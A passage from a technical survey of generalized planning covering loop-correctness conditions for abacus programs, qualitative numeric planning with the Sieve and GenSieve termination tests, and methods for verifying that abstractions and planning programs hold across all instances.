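This formula assumes that the program stays in the loop for all $l$ repetitions, so every test inside the loop must have the right result each time. We only need to check the first and last repetitions, because the value at a given test changes by a fixed amount from one repetition to the next. If it is above zero in the first and the last, it is above zero in all those between. These checks are linear conditions, which an algorithm can write down in time proportional to the length of the loop.

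The tests matter in a transport problem with two trucks. In each repetition of the loop, one truck takes a server from depot D1 to a road junction. The other collects a monitor from depot D2, picks up the server at the junction and delivers the pair. With $s$ servers and $m$ monitors at the start, $l$ repetitions leave $s - l$ servers at D1 and $m - l$ monitors at D2. The loop ends when no servers are left at D1, so $s - l = 0$. A monitor must be left at D2 before the last repetition, so $m - (l - 1) > 0$. The goal is to deliver everything, which also requires $m - l = 0$. The plan therefore works exactly when $s = m$, and it then takes $l = s$ repetitions.

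With four servers and four monitors, the loop runs four times and reaches the goal. With three servers and five monitors, it ends normally after three repetitions but leaves two monitors behind. With five servers and three monitors, the plan gets stuck in the fourth repetition, when a server is already waiting at the junction and there is no monitor to collect.

The same arithmetic proves the correctness of a plan that KPLANNER could only test up to a chosen limit. Two accumulators start at zero, and the second must reach $2k - 1$ for an input $k$. The plan first adds 1 to the first accumulator. It then loops, adding 1 to the first and 2 to the second, as long as the first is not $k$. Finally, it adds 1 to the second. After $l$ repetitions and the final step, the accumulators contain $l + 1$ and $2l + 1$. The loop stops when $l = k - 1$, so the second accumulator ends at $2k - 1$ for every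 $k \geq 1$.

### Which plans the method covers

Srivastava and colleagues prove that if every loop in an abacus program is a single cycle, they can compute exactly which starting values allow the program to reach a chosen point with chosen final values. Loops may follow one another, but no loop may contain another loop or a branch that later rejoins it. The method divides the program into loops and straight stretches, then works backwards from the final values to produce one or more sets of linear conditions on the starting values. Starting values work if and only if they satisfy every condition in at least one set.

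The result applies to plans only if actions behave like changes to counters. Srivastava and colleagues define a class of planning domains, called extended-LL domains, where they do. In these domains, an object's role must determine whether an action changes that role, and each action must move a fixed number of objects into or out of each role. An action that moves a truck along with an unknown number of packages inside it would break the second condition. PDDL-like domains qualify if all their predicates describe single objects, and so do some domains with relations, including versions of Blocksworld.

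According to Srivastava and colleagues, a plan with simple loops in these domains is guaranteed to reach the goal from every state that matches the initial abstract state and satisfies the computed conditions on the counts.

Many useful plans also need a branch inside a loop. A recycling robot, for example, must act differently when it finds paper in a bin than when it finds glass. Srivastava and colleagues allow branches that depend on what the agent senses and that skip part of the loop, provided no register has a net increase on one route through the loop and a net decrease on another. The conditions then depend on how often each branch occurs. In a version of the transport problem where servers left at the junction can get lost, the plan needs one extra server at D1 for each loss. Since the number of losses isn't known beforehand, the condition is in effect a limit on how many losses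 a given stock of servers can absorb.

These conditions are exact only if the order of the branches makes no difference. Suppose one route through a loop adds 5 to a register, while another subtracts 4 and then adds 5. If the register starts at 1, the program can complete both routes by first taking the one that only adds. The method assumes the worst-case order, so it requires a starting value of at least 4. Its conditions are still safe, but they exclude some instances that the plan could solve. Sieve and other tests for more complicated nested loops use a different model of how quantities change.

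### Experiments with learned loops

In their 2008 experiments, Srivastava and colleagues gave Aranda a plan for transporting six pairs of servers and monitors. Aranda found the loop and determined that the resulting plan works for three or more pairs. They also gave it a plan for rebuilding a tower of six pairs of red and blue blocks so that the colours alternate. Aranda extracted three successive loops from this plan, which work for four or more pairs.

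Aranda found the loops in less than a second but took four to six minutes to read TVLA's output, which the researchers attribute to a slow parser. They compared Aranda with SGPlan5, a winner of the 2006 planning competition. When they gave SGPlan5 the alternating-colour goal as a general formula, it ran for 1,500 seconds without solving a tower of ten pairs. For the main comparison, they therefore made the problem easier by giving the competing planners each block's final position.

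Computing the conditions for a finished plan is much faster. In 2010, Srivastava and colleagues did this for ten plans, taking at most 0.06 seconds for each. In one plan, an agent goes to the north-east corner of a grid and then repeatedly moves one cell west and one cell south to reach the south-west corner. The method correctly determined that this plan works only on square grids.

A plan learned from a single example includes only the branches that occur in that example. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein therefore merge several examples into one plan in *Abstract Planning with Unknown Object Quantities and Properties* (2009). Their recycling problem has rows of bins that each contain either paper or glass. A plan learned from an example with only paper solves $n$ of the $2^{n+1} - 1$ possible instances with up to $n$ bins, which is 8 out of 511 for eight bins. Adding an example with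 one glass object raises the coverage to about a quarter. A third example, in which the robot reaches the last bin, raises it to about half. A fourth, in which the last object is glass, completes the plan.

A computer can also generate the examples. In *Merging Example Plans into Generalized Plans for Non-deterministic Environments* (2010), Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein look for abstract states that the current plan does not handle. They turn such a state into a concrete instance, with at least six objects for each summary object, and have a classical planner solve it. With that many objects, the solution is likely to repeat itself often enough to reveal a loop.

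### Loops that guide a search

In *Revisiting Landmarks*, Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt (2026) also learn loops from solved instances, but use them to guide a planner's search. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for an instance, such as "the truck is carrying package pk1". Such landmarks name particular objects, so a planner has to compute them again for each instance. Hanou and colleagues replace them with generalized landmarks that fit any instance, such as "the truck is carrying a package that is not yet at its destination".

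Their graph for a delivery problem has four landmarks in a loop: the truck reaches a package, picks it up, reaches the package's destination and drops it there. The loop ends when every package is at its destination. A counter evaluated in the initial state gives the number of rounds, so with three packages there are twelve landmarks. The planner still searches for a plan for each instance, but it gives priority to states that have passed more landmarks.

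Hanou and colleagues compared this with a standard heuristic that estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring the negative effects of actions. They wrote some graphs by hand and learned others from five small solved instances per domain. The table gives the number of instances solved. For learned graphs, it gives the best result from their main experiment.

| Domain | Instances | Standard heuristic | Graph written by hand | Best learned graph |
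|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 30 | 29 | 30 | 12 |
| Ferry | 57 | 49 | 57 | 19 |
| Childsnack | 30 | 4 | 30 | no loop found |

The hand-written graphs did very well, although the one for Ferry needed extra distance estimates to solve all 57 instances. Learning was much less reliable. It found a graph with a loop in only five of twenty domains, and these graphs usually solved fewer instances than the standard heuristic. In a newspaper-delivery domain, however, the learned graphs solved 13 of 30 instances and the standard heuristic solved 10.

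Hanou and colleagues do not prove that a learned landmark or loop count is right for instances outside the training set. Any plan the search returns is still valid for its instance, because the planner builds it from applicable actions and checks the goal. But a wrong landmark can prevent the planner from finding a plan, because the planner discards all other states in its queue whenever it repeats or leaves a loop. In Spanner, a domain with dead ends, the search failed in this way or reached some other dead end on 8 of 30 instances.

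## Planning with quantities that only go up or down

*Qualitative Numeric Planning* (Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2011) avoids the undecidability of plans with exact counters by making the numbers less precise. In its model, an action raises or lowers a quantity by an unknown positive amount, and a plan can test only whether the quantity is zero. The model can describe shovelling snow, refuelling a truck or taking blocks off a tower, but it can't do exact arithmetic.

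### What a QNP contains

The model is known as a qualitative numeric problem, or QNP. The original version had only numerical variables. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, add variables that are true or false, and define a QNP as

$$Q = \langle F, V, I, O, G \rangle.$$

F is the set of true-or-false variables, and V is the set of numerical variables, whose values are non-negative real numbers. I describes the initial states, O contains the actions, and G is the goal. The only conditions allowed on a numerical variable X are X = 0 and X > 0. An action can have the effect Inc(X), which raises X, or Dec(X), which lowers it. Any action that lowers X must have X > 0 as a precondition.

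These rules alone would let X fall from 1 to ½, then to ¼, and so on without ever reaching zero. A QNP therefore assumes that in each run, every change is at least some fixed ε > 0, except that a decrease can be smaller if it takes the variable to zero. So if actions keep lowering a variable and never raise it, it must reach zero.

A policy for a QNP picks the next action based on the values of the true-or-false variables and on which numerical variables are zero. It solves the QNP if, for every ε, all its runs from the initial states reach the goal.

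### Why coarse numbers make the problem decidable

Plans with loops can simulate a Turing machine by storing data in exact counters. In a QNP, a plan can only increase or decrease a quantity by an unspecified amount, so the stored number would be lost.

For the same reason, a plan gains nothing from knowing a variable's exact value beyond whether it is zero. Whether X is 10 or 3, the next decrease may take it to zero or leave it positive. Srivastava and colleagues use this to prove that if any policy solves the problem, even one that reads exact values, then some policy that tests only for zero also solves it. With k variables in total, there are $2^k$ combinations of test results, and so at most $|O|^{2^k}$ ways to assign one of the $|O|$ actions to each combination. An algorithm can try them all if it can check whether a given policy works.

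When actions change a variable by exact amounts, an agent may need to know the variable's value to choose the right action. *Tractability of Planning with Loops* (Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which an agent must choose between two actions that both add 1 to z. The first leads to the goal only if z is then at least 5, and the second only if z is then below 5. If z starts at 3 or 4, an agent that knows which can choose correctly, but an agent that can test only whether z is below 5 cannot.

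### Clearing three blocks

The QNP for clearing a block x has the same two variables as the feature-based policy for this task, H (the hand holds a block) and n (the number of blocks above x). At the start, H is false and n > 0. The goal is n = 0. There are two actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| pick up | H is false, n > 0 | H becomes true, n decreases |
| put away | H is true | H becomes false |

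With three blocks above x, the policy alternates between the two actions:

| H | n | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| false | 3 | pick up |
| true | 2 | put away |
| false | 2 | pick up |
| true | 1 | put away |
| false | 1 | pick up |
| true | 0 | none, goal reached |

The policy tests only H and whether n is zero, so the same two rules work for 300 blocks. If n starts at r, the policy needs at most r/ε pickups, rounded up. For real blocks ε is 1, which gives three pickups here.

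The QNP also permits runs that no tower could produce, such as one in which n falls from 3 to 0 in a single pickup. These extra runs do no harm, because a policy that works for decreases of any size also works when every decrease is one. A separate proof is needed to show that the two abstract actions match what the robot can do on every real tower.

A useful QNP needs variables that a program can compute quickly from the state. Bonet and Geffner point out that one variable and one action are enough for any class of problems, if the variable is the distance to the goal and the action reduces it. But computing that distance is usually as hard as planning.

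### A loop inside a loop

In a second example, X and Y both start above zero and the goal is X = 0. Action *a* needs X > 0 and Y = 0. It lowers X but raises Y. Action *b* needs Y > 0 and lowers Y. The solution has one loop inside another:

```
while X > 0:
    while Y > 0:
        b        (lowers Y)
    a            (lowers X, raises Y)
```

Suppose X starts at 2 and Y at 1. One use of *b* may bring Y to zero, after which *a* may lower X to 1 and raise Y to 50. The inner loop then has to bring Y down from 50 before *a* can lower X again. Each *a* can raise Y by any finite amount, so the number of steps can't be predicted. The policy still always ends, because X never rises and Y rises only when X falls.

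Srivastava and colleagues give a household version of this problem. Snow covers a driveway and the walkway that leads to it. A snow-blower clears snow from the driveway but spills some onto the walkway, where someone has to shovel it away. One solution is to shovel the walkway clear after each use of the snow-blower.

### From unknown amounts to two outcomes

A QNP has infinitely many states, since X can be any non-negative number. Srivastava and colleagues translate it into a FOND problem, which has finitely many states but allows an action to have several possible outcomes. Bonet and Geffner describe the translation in three steps:

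- Replace each numerical variable X with a true-or-false variable for "X = 0".
- Replace Inc(X) with the effect "X > 0".
- Replace Dec(X) with two possible outcomes, "X > 0" and "X = 0".

In the FOND version of block clearing, a pickup fills the hand and leaves either some blocks above x or none. Existing FOND planners can take this version as input. They usually search for a strong cyclic solution, which is a policy that can still reach the goal from every state it reaches.

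A strong cyclic solution can still run forever in the original QNP. Suppose the robot can also put a block back on the tower, which makes H false and raises n. The policy "pick up the top block, then put it back" is strong cyclic in the FOND problem, because any pickup might leave n at zero. But with three blocks, n alternates between 3 and 2 forever.

The two models make different fairness assumptions. FOND planning makes the same assumption as for the faulty axe, so repeated pickups must eventually leave n at zero. A QNP guarantees that n reaches zero only if actions keep lowering it and eventually stop raising it. In another example, from Srivastava and colleagues, a robot can tap a tower, and each tap may or may not topple it. Tapping repeatedly is a strong cyclic plan, but the tower might never fall. If the robot can also unstack blocks, a strong cyclic planner could return either plan,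 whereas their method returns the unstacking plan because every step lowers the tower.

A policy solves a QNP exactly when it is strong cyclic for the FOND problem and all its runs in the QNP end. A simple search through a finite graph can check the first condition, but the second needs a separate test.

### The Sieve test

Srivastava and colleagues call their termination test Sieve. It starts from a graph of the states that the policy can reach, with an arrow for each possible outcome of the policy's action. The X and Y example has three states, called "start", "middle" and "goal" here, and four arrows:

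| Arrow | From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start (X > 0, Y > 0) | *b* | start |
| 2 | start (X > 0, Y > 0) | *b* | middle |
| 3 | middle (X > 0, Y = 0) | *a* | start |
| 4 | middle (X > 0, Y = 0) | *a* | goal (X = 0, Y > 0) |

Sieve first finds the graph's strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states in which every state can reach every other. Start and middle form one component, because arrow 2 goes one way and arrow 3 goes back. The goal is a component by itself. Any endless run eventually stays inside one component, so Sieve can examine each one separately.

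Sieve then looks for a variable that some action in the component lowers and none raises. X qualifies, but Y does not, because *b* lowers it and *a* raises it. Sieve therefore removes arrow 3, the one that lowers X within the component.

Now the policy has no way back from middle to start, so Sieve computes the components again. Start is now a component on its own, with arrow 1 leading from start back to start. In this smaller component, *b* lowers Y and nothing raises it, so Sieve removes arrow 1 as well. The remaining arrows lead from start to middle to goal and contain no cycle, so Sieve reports that the policy terminates.

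A run can follow each removed arrow only finitely often. Nothing raises X, so the policy can follow arrow 3 only finitely often. After the last time it does, nothing raises Y, so it can follow arrow 1 only finitely often too.

For the robot that puts blocks back, the graph has a single cycle that both lowers and raises n, so Sieve can't remove any edges and reports that the policy does not terminate.

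Under QNP rules, Sieve always gives the right answer. Srivastava and colleagues prove that whenever it gets stuck with a cycle, an endless run exists. In the remaining component, every variable that goes down also goes up somewhere, so we can start with large values and follow a route through the component that includes all the necessary increases. If we make the increases large and the decreases small, except where a variable has to reach zero, every variable that is positive at the start of the route is at least as high at the end. The run can then repeat the route forever. Sieve takes time polynomial in the number of states in the graph, although that number can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

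When step sizes are fixed, a "terminates" answer from Sieve is still correct, because a fixed step is a special case of an unknown one. A "does not terminate" answer may be wrong, because the endless run might require step sizes that never occur.

### Several thresholds instead of only zero

Some plans need to compare a quantity with a threshold other than zero. Srivastava and colleagues (2015) describe a mining problem in which an agent must produce a target amount of iron and needs certain minimum amounts of ore and coal to smelt it. They compare two policies. Both mine ore and coal together when both are short, and smelt when there is enough of each. When only one is short, the first policy sells the other, while the second mines more of the one that is short.

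Both are strong cyclic, but the first can run forever because it may mine enough coal but too little ore, sell the coal, and start again. The second always ends. It never sells anything, so ore and coal keep rising until the agent can smelt, and each round of smelting brings the iron closer to its target.

The second policy's outer loop ends because iron increases, but the original Sieve considers only decreases. Srivastava and colleagues therefore extended it to Progress-Sieve, which also removes arrows that raise a variable towards a higher threshold if nothing in the component lowers it. Like Sieve, Progress-Sieve always answers correctly when actions change variables by unknown amounts. When actions change them by exact steps, only its "terminates" answers are reliable. If an action can also have no effect, as when an axe misses, no policy with a loop is certain to end.

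### Searching for policies

The simplest planner generates policies one by one and tests each with Sieve until it finds one that works. In 2011, Srivastava and colleagues ran such a planner on a laptop-class processor. It solved the X and Y problem in 0.01 seconds, the snow problem in 0.02, a delivery problem with fuel in 0.7, and a problem about a trash-collecting robot in 30. They warn that it slows down rapidly as variables are added, because the number of possible policies is doubly exponential in the number of variables.

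A faster method, developed by 2015, solves concrete instances with a classical planner and merges the solutions into one policy. A ten-variable version of the nested-loop problem has $10^{1024}$ possible policies and only one solution. The method found that solution in 2.2 seconds after solving a single instance.

They also used it to plan how a PR2, a two-armed research robot, could do the laundry. The robot can't tell exactly how many clothes are in a heap or how many it will pick up with each grasp, so a model with unknown amounts suits the problem well. In under a second, the method produced a plan with loops for filling a basket, carrying it to the laundry room and loading the washer. Within the model, this plan works for any finite number of clothes.

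### Building the termination test into the problem

Another option is to use an existing FOND planner, but such planners normally return only one strong cyclic policy. If that policy fails Sieve, the planner has to be made to produce another. Bonet and Geffner avoid this by adding bookkeeping to the FOND problem so that every strong cyclic solution also terminates.

The bookkeeping uses a stack of numerical variables, and the policy can push a variable onto the top or pop the top one off. Two rules connect the stack to the original actions:

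- An action that lowers variables is applicable only if at least one of them is on the stack.
- An action that raises a variable is applicable only if that variable is not on the stack.

Under these rules alone, a policy could pop a variable, raise it, and push it back forever. To prevent this, a counter for each stack height records how many times the policy has pushed a variable there. When a counter reaches its limit, the policy can no longer push a variable at that height. Lowering a variable on the stack resets the counters for all heights above it.

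For the X and Y problem, the policy pushes X and then Y. It applies *b* until Y is zero, then pops Y before applying *a*, because *a* raises Y. Applying *a* also lowers X, which resets the counter for pushes above X, so the policy can push Y again and repeat. X stays on the stack throughout, which matches the order in which Sieve removed the two variables.

The policy that puts blocks back on the tower is no longer strong cyclic. It needs n on the stack to pick up a block and off the stack to put the block back, so it has to push n in every round. No other variable lies below n whose decrease could reset the counter, so the counter eventually reaches its limit and the policy gets stuck.

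Bonet and Geffner's proof that every solution terminates generalizes these two cases. Suppose a strong cyclic policy has an endless run. The policy must lower a variable in at least one of the states that recur, because only actions that lower a variable have more than one outcome. Of the variables it lowers in these states, take one at the lowest position on the stack. If the policy kept popping and pushing this variable, a counter would reach its limit, because the loop lowers no variable beneath it on the stack. The variable must therefore stay on the stack, where no action can raise it. Since the policy keeps lowering it, it must reach zero in the QNP, so the run cannot continue forever.

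They also prove the converse, that any solution to the QNP yields a solution to the new FOND problem. This requires a counter limit of $1 + 2^n$, where n is now the total number of variables. A binary counter needs only n + 1 bits to reach this limit, so the translation takes polynomial time.

An earlier, simpler reduction from 2017, which Bonet and Geffner co-authored, turned out to be wrong. It gave each variable a flag that, when set, blocked increases until the variable reached zero. In Bonet and Geffner's counterexample, a loop lowers X twice, the second time to zero, and then raises it again. The policy can set the flag just before the second decrease and clear it just after, so the reduction accepts a loop that may never end.

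Some QNPs can be solved without the stack or the counters. If the variables can be ordered so that every action that raises one variable also lowers a later one, every strong cyclic solution of the simple translation terminates. The X and Y problem meets this condition with the order Y, X, because the only action that raises Y also lowers X.

### How hard QNPs are

An algorithm can decide whether a QNP has a solution by trying every policy and testing each with Sieve. This uses exponential memory and might take doubly exponential time. The new reduction to FOND planning gives a better bound, because deciding whether a FOND problem has a strong cyclic solution takes only exponential time.

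Bonet and Geffner also prove that QNPs are no easier than FOND problems, by translating FOND problems into QNPs. They replace each action that has several outcomes with a "wheel of fortune". The modified action raises a new variable by an unknown amount, and further actions then lower it step by step while a pointer cycles through the list of outcomes. When the variable reaches zero, the outcome under the pointer happens.

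The wheel could keep skipping an outcome forever, which FOND planning assumes cannot happen. Bonet and Geffner therefore give each outcome another variable that rises when the wheel selects that outcome and falls when it selects a different one. If this variable reaches zero, the goal counts as reached in the QNP, so a policy does not fail because of runs that skip an outcome for too long.

Deciding whether a FOND problem has a solution was already known to be EXP-complete, meaning that it can be done in exponential time and is at least as hard as any other problem that can. Because FOND problems and QNPs can be translated into each other, deciding whether a QNP has a solution is also EXP-complete.

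### Experiments with QNP planners

Bonet and Geffner tested their translation on four QNPs. They solved the resulting FOND problems with FOND-SAT, a planner that searches for a small controller by giving a standard solver a series of Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems.

| Task | Numerical variables | Facts in FOND problem | Actions in FOND problem | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
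| Clear block x | 1 | 20 | 16 | 0.08 |
| Put block x on block y | 2 | 47 | 35 | 2.55 |
| Move balls to another room with grippers | 3 | 54 | 47 | 11.25 |
| Deliver packages on a grid | 3 | 54 | 40 | 2.99 |

Each translation took less than 0.01 seconds. Most of the facts describe the stack and counters (50 of the 54 in the gripper problem), which suggests that the bookkeeping would require a lot of computation with more variables. The times also cover only solving the QNP, which may not match the original problem. The QNP for deliveries, for example, assumes that moving towards a package always means moving away from the drop-off point, which is false on a real grid.

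The solutions can use the stack and counters as memory, but none of the four tasks required it. Bonet and Geffner leave open whether memory is ever needed. Srivastava and colleagues had already stated a theorem in 2015 that implies it isn't. They found that finite memory never makes an unsolvable problem solvable when the amounts are unknown.

Two newer approaches are faster than translating QNPs into FOND problems. One translates QNPs into FOND+ problems, which are FOND problems with explicit fairness assumptions. The other searches for a QNP solution directly, using DSET, the planner presented in *A Native Qualitative Numeric Planning Solver Based on AND/OR Graph Search* (Zeng, Liang and Liu, 2022). DSET was about ten times as fast as the FOND translation and about as fast as the FOND+ translation.

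Shi, Dong and Liu (2025), in *Solving QNP and FOND+ with Generating, Testing and Forbidding*, return to generating and testing. They use the FOND planner PRP to generate a strong cyclic solution, then test whether it terminates. If it doesn't, they forbid it and continue the search. They report that their planner scales better than earlier QNP and FOND+ planners, so the separate termination test that Bonet and Geffner removed seems practical if the planner forbids failed candidates.

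### Back to exact steps

If a cycle lowers a counter by 1 twice and then raises it by 1, the counter loses one unit per round, so the cycle must end. Sieve can't show that it ends, because the same cycle both lowers and raises the counter. If the amounts were unknown, Sieve's result would be correct, since the increase could be as large as the two decreases together.

The arithmetic for simple loops in the previous section can handle this cycle. Loops inside other loops are much harder to handle, because a run can combine any number of rounds of one loop with parts of another. *Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, 2022) presents GenSieve, a test that adds up the net changes in such plans. It applies to finite-state controllers whose actions change counters by fixed amounts and whose runs stop if the next step would take a counter below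 zero.

GenSieve first divides the controller into a hierarchy of loops. It removes one control state from a strongly connected component, which breaks some of the cycles. The remaining cycles form smaller components, which are the inner loops. GenSieve repeats this on each one until no cycles are left.

In Srivastava's main example, the largest component has eight control states. Removing one of them, q2, leaves an inner loop with two states and a more complicated inner component with four. Every endless run must therefore either eventually stay inside one of these inner components or return to q2 infinitely often. Shrinking each inner component to a single point leaves only three routes from q2 back to itself, so GenSieve can check them all.

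GenSieve computes the net change in every counter along each route, along the routes inside the inner components, and along direct paths through those components. If every route has a net decrease in some counter that no route increases overall, the controller must terminate. Otherwise, GenSieve looks for counters that go down overall on every route that affects them. A run can lower such a counter only finitely often, so GenSieve removes the steps that lower it and repeats the analysis.

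We can see how this works by changing the X and Y example. Suppose each round of the outer loop lowers X by 1 twice, raises it by 1 once, and raises Y by 5. Each round of the inner loop lowers Y by 1 twice and raises it by 1 once. Sieve can't remove anything, because both variables go up and down. GenSieve finds these net changes:

| Route | Change in X | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| One round of the outer loop | −1 | +5 |
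| One round of the inner loop | 0 | −1 |

The inner loop lowers Y, but the outer loop raises it, so the decrease does not yet prove that the inner loop ends. Nothing raises X, so GenSieve removes the steps that lower it, which breaks the outer loop. Only the inner loop remains in the second pass, and each round lowers Y by one, so the controller terminates.

Srivastava notes that the method can also handle unknown amounts if they have suitable limits. For example, if each round consists of two scoops that each remove at least 2 kilograms of snow, followed by a spill that adds back at most 3, every round removes at least 1 kilogram overall.

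### What GenSieve can miss

Srivastava proves that GenSieve is sound, meaning that a controller always terminates if GenSieve reports that it does. When GenSieve can't find a proof, it returns "unknown". It must return this for some controllers that do terminate, because no algorithm can recognise every terminating controller when steps are exact.

GenSieve also fails to recognize some terminating controllers for more avoidable reasons. It ignores every test in the controller except the rule that counters can't fall below zero, so it can't prove that a loop ends if the proof depends on another test. The result can also depend on which control states it removes first. Srivastava gives a controller with six control states for which one hierarchy leads to "terminating" and another to "unknown". Since a "terminating" result is always correct, one can try several hierarchies and accept the first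 proof, but the number of hierarchies grows exponentially with the number of control states.

The experiments ran a preliminary Python version of GenSieve on a laptop. Srivastava presents randomly generated controllers with four to ten control states. GenSieve usually took one to two seconds to prove that they terminate, while Sieve could not prove it for any of them. The hardest had ten control states and seven variables, and needed four rounds of analysis.

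These controllers were chosen because GenSieve succeeds on them where Sieve fails, and Srivastava gives no overall success rate. They are random graphs rather than solutions to planning problems. For a real plan, proving termination would not be enough, because a run that gets stuck when a counter is too low also counts as terminating. One would still have to show that every run ends at the goal.

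## Proving that an abstraction or a program fits every instance

A policy that solves a QNP also works on real towers or deliveries if the QNP is a sound abstraction of them. *Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Bonet, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2019) defines soundness one abstract action at a time. An abstract action is sound if, in every reachable state of every instance in the class where its preconditions hold, at least one real action is applicable and changes the features exactly as the abstract action does. The whole abstraction is sound if all its actions are sound, its initial condition fits every instance, and its goal condition implies the real goal.

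A solution to a sound abstraction solves every instance in the class. Whenever the policy picks an abstract action, some real action has the same effect on the features, so each real run matches a run of the policy on the QNP. Every such QNP run reaches the abstract goal, and the real goal holds whenever the abstract goal does. The numerical features count objects, so each change is at least one, which satisfies the QNP's requirement of a minimum change.

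The QNP for clearing block x had two features, H (the hand holds a block) and n (the number of blocks above x). Suppose we leave out H and keep a single abstract action that requires n > 0 and lowers n. The QNP becomes easier to solve, by repeating this action until n is zero. But on a tower with three blocks above x, the robot gets stuck after lifting the top block. Its hand is full, so it can only put the block down or stack it, and neither lowers n. The plan works with one block above x, so testing only the smallest towers would not reveal the error.

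The same one-feature abstraction is sound in the version of Blocksworld that Bonet and colleagues use. Their version has no hand, and a single action moves a block from a tower to the table or onto another block. Whether an abstraction is sound therefore depends on the domain and the class of instances.

### Formulas that mark out the covered instances

Some methods learn a QNP abstraction from a small sample of states and actions, which guarantees at best that the abstraction is sound for that sample. Bonet and colleagues use such an abstraction and the domain to derive logical formulas that describe a class of instances on which the abstraction is guaranteed to be sound.

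For each pair of an abstract action and a real action schema, they work out what must be true of the current state for the real action to have the right effect. In block clearing, the abstract action lowers the number of blocks above a fixed block A. Moving block $z_1$ from block $z_2$ to the table achieves this if

$$clear(z_1) \wedge on(z_1,z_2) \wedge on^*(z_2,A) \wedge \forall y\,\big(on(z_1,y) \wedge on^*(y,A) \Rightarrow y=z_2\big).$$

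Here $on^*(z_2,A)$ means that $z_2$ is A or somewhere above it. In words, $z_1$ is clear and rests on $z_2$, which is part of the tower on A, and $z_1$ rests on no other block of that tower. The last condition rules out a block that rests on two blocks of the tower at once. No real block of this kind does, but a PDDL domain doesn't forbid it, and such a block would still be above A after the robot removed it from $z_2$.

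A second formula deals with moving a block onto another block that is clear and is neither A nor above A. The guarantee then covers every instance that meets two requirements. The instance must match the abstraction's initial and goal conditions, and whenever a reachable state has a block above A, some choice of blocks must satisfy one of the two formulas. Ordinary towers always meet the second requirement. A PDDL domain also permits circular towers, which do not meet it, so the method automatically derives an assumption that excludes them.

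The derivation is only approximate for relations like "above". When an action changes which blocks rest directly on which, first-order logic can't always express the new "above" relation in terms of the old state. Bonet and colleagues therefore use two formulas, a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for x to be above A afterwards. To show that n falls, they require that every block that might be above A afterwards was already above it, and that at least one block that was above A certainly no longer is. This excludes actions that add some blocks above A but remove more, even though these also reduce n.

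The method also applies to an abstraction that an earlier system learned for Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between two rooms. The formulas follow from the actions' preconditions and simple facts that a program can compute quickly (for example, a ball in a gripper is not also in a room). The abstraction is therefore sound for any number of balls and grippers.

In general, someone still has to prove that the formulas hold in every reachable state of an instance. Bonet and colleagues leave that proof to future work with theorem provers. Their method also can't handle features that measure distances.

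### Checking soundness with a solver

*Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) uses the solver Z3 to prove that an abstraction is sound. Z3 checks whether logical formulas can be true, but it may fail to reach an answer. The user supplies the abstraction and a mapping that defines each abstract variable as a formula or a count, and each abstract action as a short program of real actions.

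The pickup action in block clearing requires two main proofs. The first is that whenever the hand is empty and n > 0, the robot can lift a clear block above x. The second is that lifting it fills the hand and lowers n by one. Without the feature H, the first proof fails because the hand might already be full.

The second statement compares two states, so the method uses regression, which turns a statement about the state after an action into an equivalent one about the state before. For example, block u rests on block v after `unstack(b,c)` exactly when u rested on v before and the pair (u, v) is not (b, c). After regression, every statement to be proved is about a single state, which may contain any number of objects.

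Counting needs special treatment because first-order logic has no general way to compare the sizes of two sets. Cui, Kuang and Liu allow a count to change only by one, which can be described without numbers. For example, the number of blocks above x falls by one exactly when one block stops being above x and no other block starts or stops being above x.

They also developed a way to handle transitive closure, which is needed for relations like "above". The required update is simple in block clearing, because lifting a clear block off a tower only removes the "above" relations between that block and the blocks beneath it.

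The method has three main restrictions:

- Each abstract action must have only one possible outcome.
- The real program for an abstract action can't contain a loop, which rules out an action such as "walk to the next spanner" if the distance varies.
- The user must supply the state constraints, which are facts true in all reachable states, such as that every tower has a clear top.

Bonet and colleagues' method produces a condition of this last kind, but here the condition is an input, and the proof applies only to instances that satisfy it.

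Cui, Kuang and Liu tested the system on abstractions for seven domains, and it proved each one sound in about 3.5 to 10.2 seconds. The tests show that the method is practical for correct abstractions, but not how useful its output is when an abstraction is wrong. The version published a year later, *Automatic Verification for Soundness of Bounded QNP Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (2023), concentrates on bounded QNPs, in which variables are whole numbers that change by exactly one.

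### Translating a program into arithmetic

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF*, verify the plan instead of the abstraction. Their plans are programs whose actions change whole-number variables and true-or-false variables. In one problem, blocks x and y are in separate towers and the goal is to put x on y. If nx and ny are the numbers of blocks above x and y, this program solves it:

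```
while ny ≠ 0: move the top block above y to the table
while nx ≠ 0: move the top block above x to the table
put x on y
```

Fang and colleagues translate the program into formulas that describe its complete runs. For the first loop, they introduce a number N for the rounds and a function ny(k) for the value of ny after k rounds. The formulas require that

- ny(k) > 0 for every k from 0 to N − 1, so that there is a block to move;
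- ny(k + 1) = ny(k) − 1 for the same values of k;
- ny(N) = 0, so that the loop ends.

If ny starts at 3, N = 3 satisfies all the formulas. If ny started at −1, no N would satisfy them, because the loop could not run properly to its end. So if the formulas have a solution for every permitted starting state, the program always stops without attempting an inapplicable action. It reaches the goal if the goal is true at the end of every such solution.

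No algorithm can settle these questions for all programs, because the formulas combine integer arithmetic with unknown functions such as ny(k). But for simple loops, we can replace the function with an ordinary expression. Here ny(k) is the starting value minus k, and N is the starting value. The whole program then behaves like a single action. It requires that nx and ny are not negative and that x is not on y, and it leaves x on y with nx = 0 and ny = 1. The remaining formulas use only linear integer arithmetic (addition and comparison of whole numbers), which has a decision procedure.

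This simplification works for programs without branches, nested loops or actions whose effects depend on the state. Each loop must run until a linear expression such as n − y reaches zero, and exactly one variable in that expression must change, by one per iteration. These limits are tighter than those of Srivastava and colleagues, whose method for computing the conditions for simple loops allows some branches inside a loop.

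Fang and colleagues took 47 problems from earlier work and used an existing system to generate 182 programs, each from two to five sample starting states. For 31 of the problems, at least one program was in the decidable class. The verifier checked each program in that class in under a second, including one of length 541.

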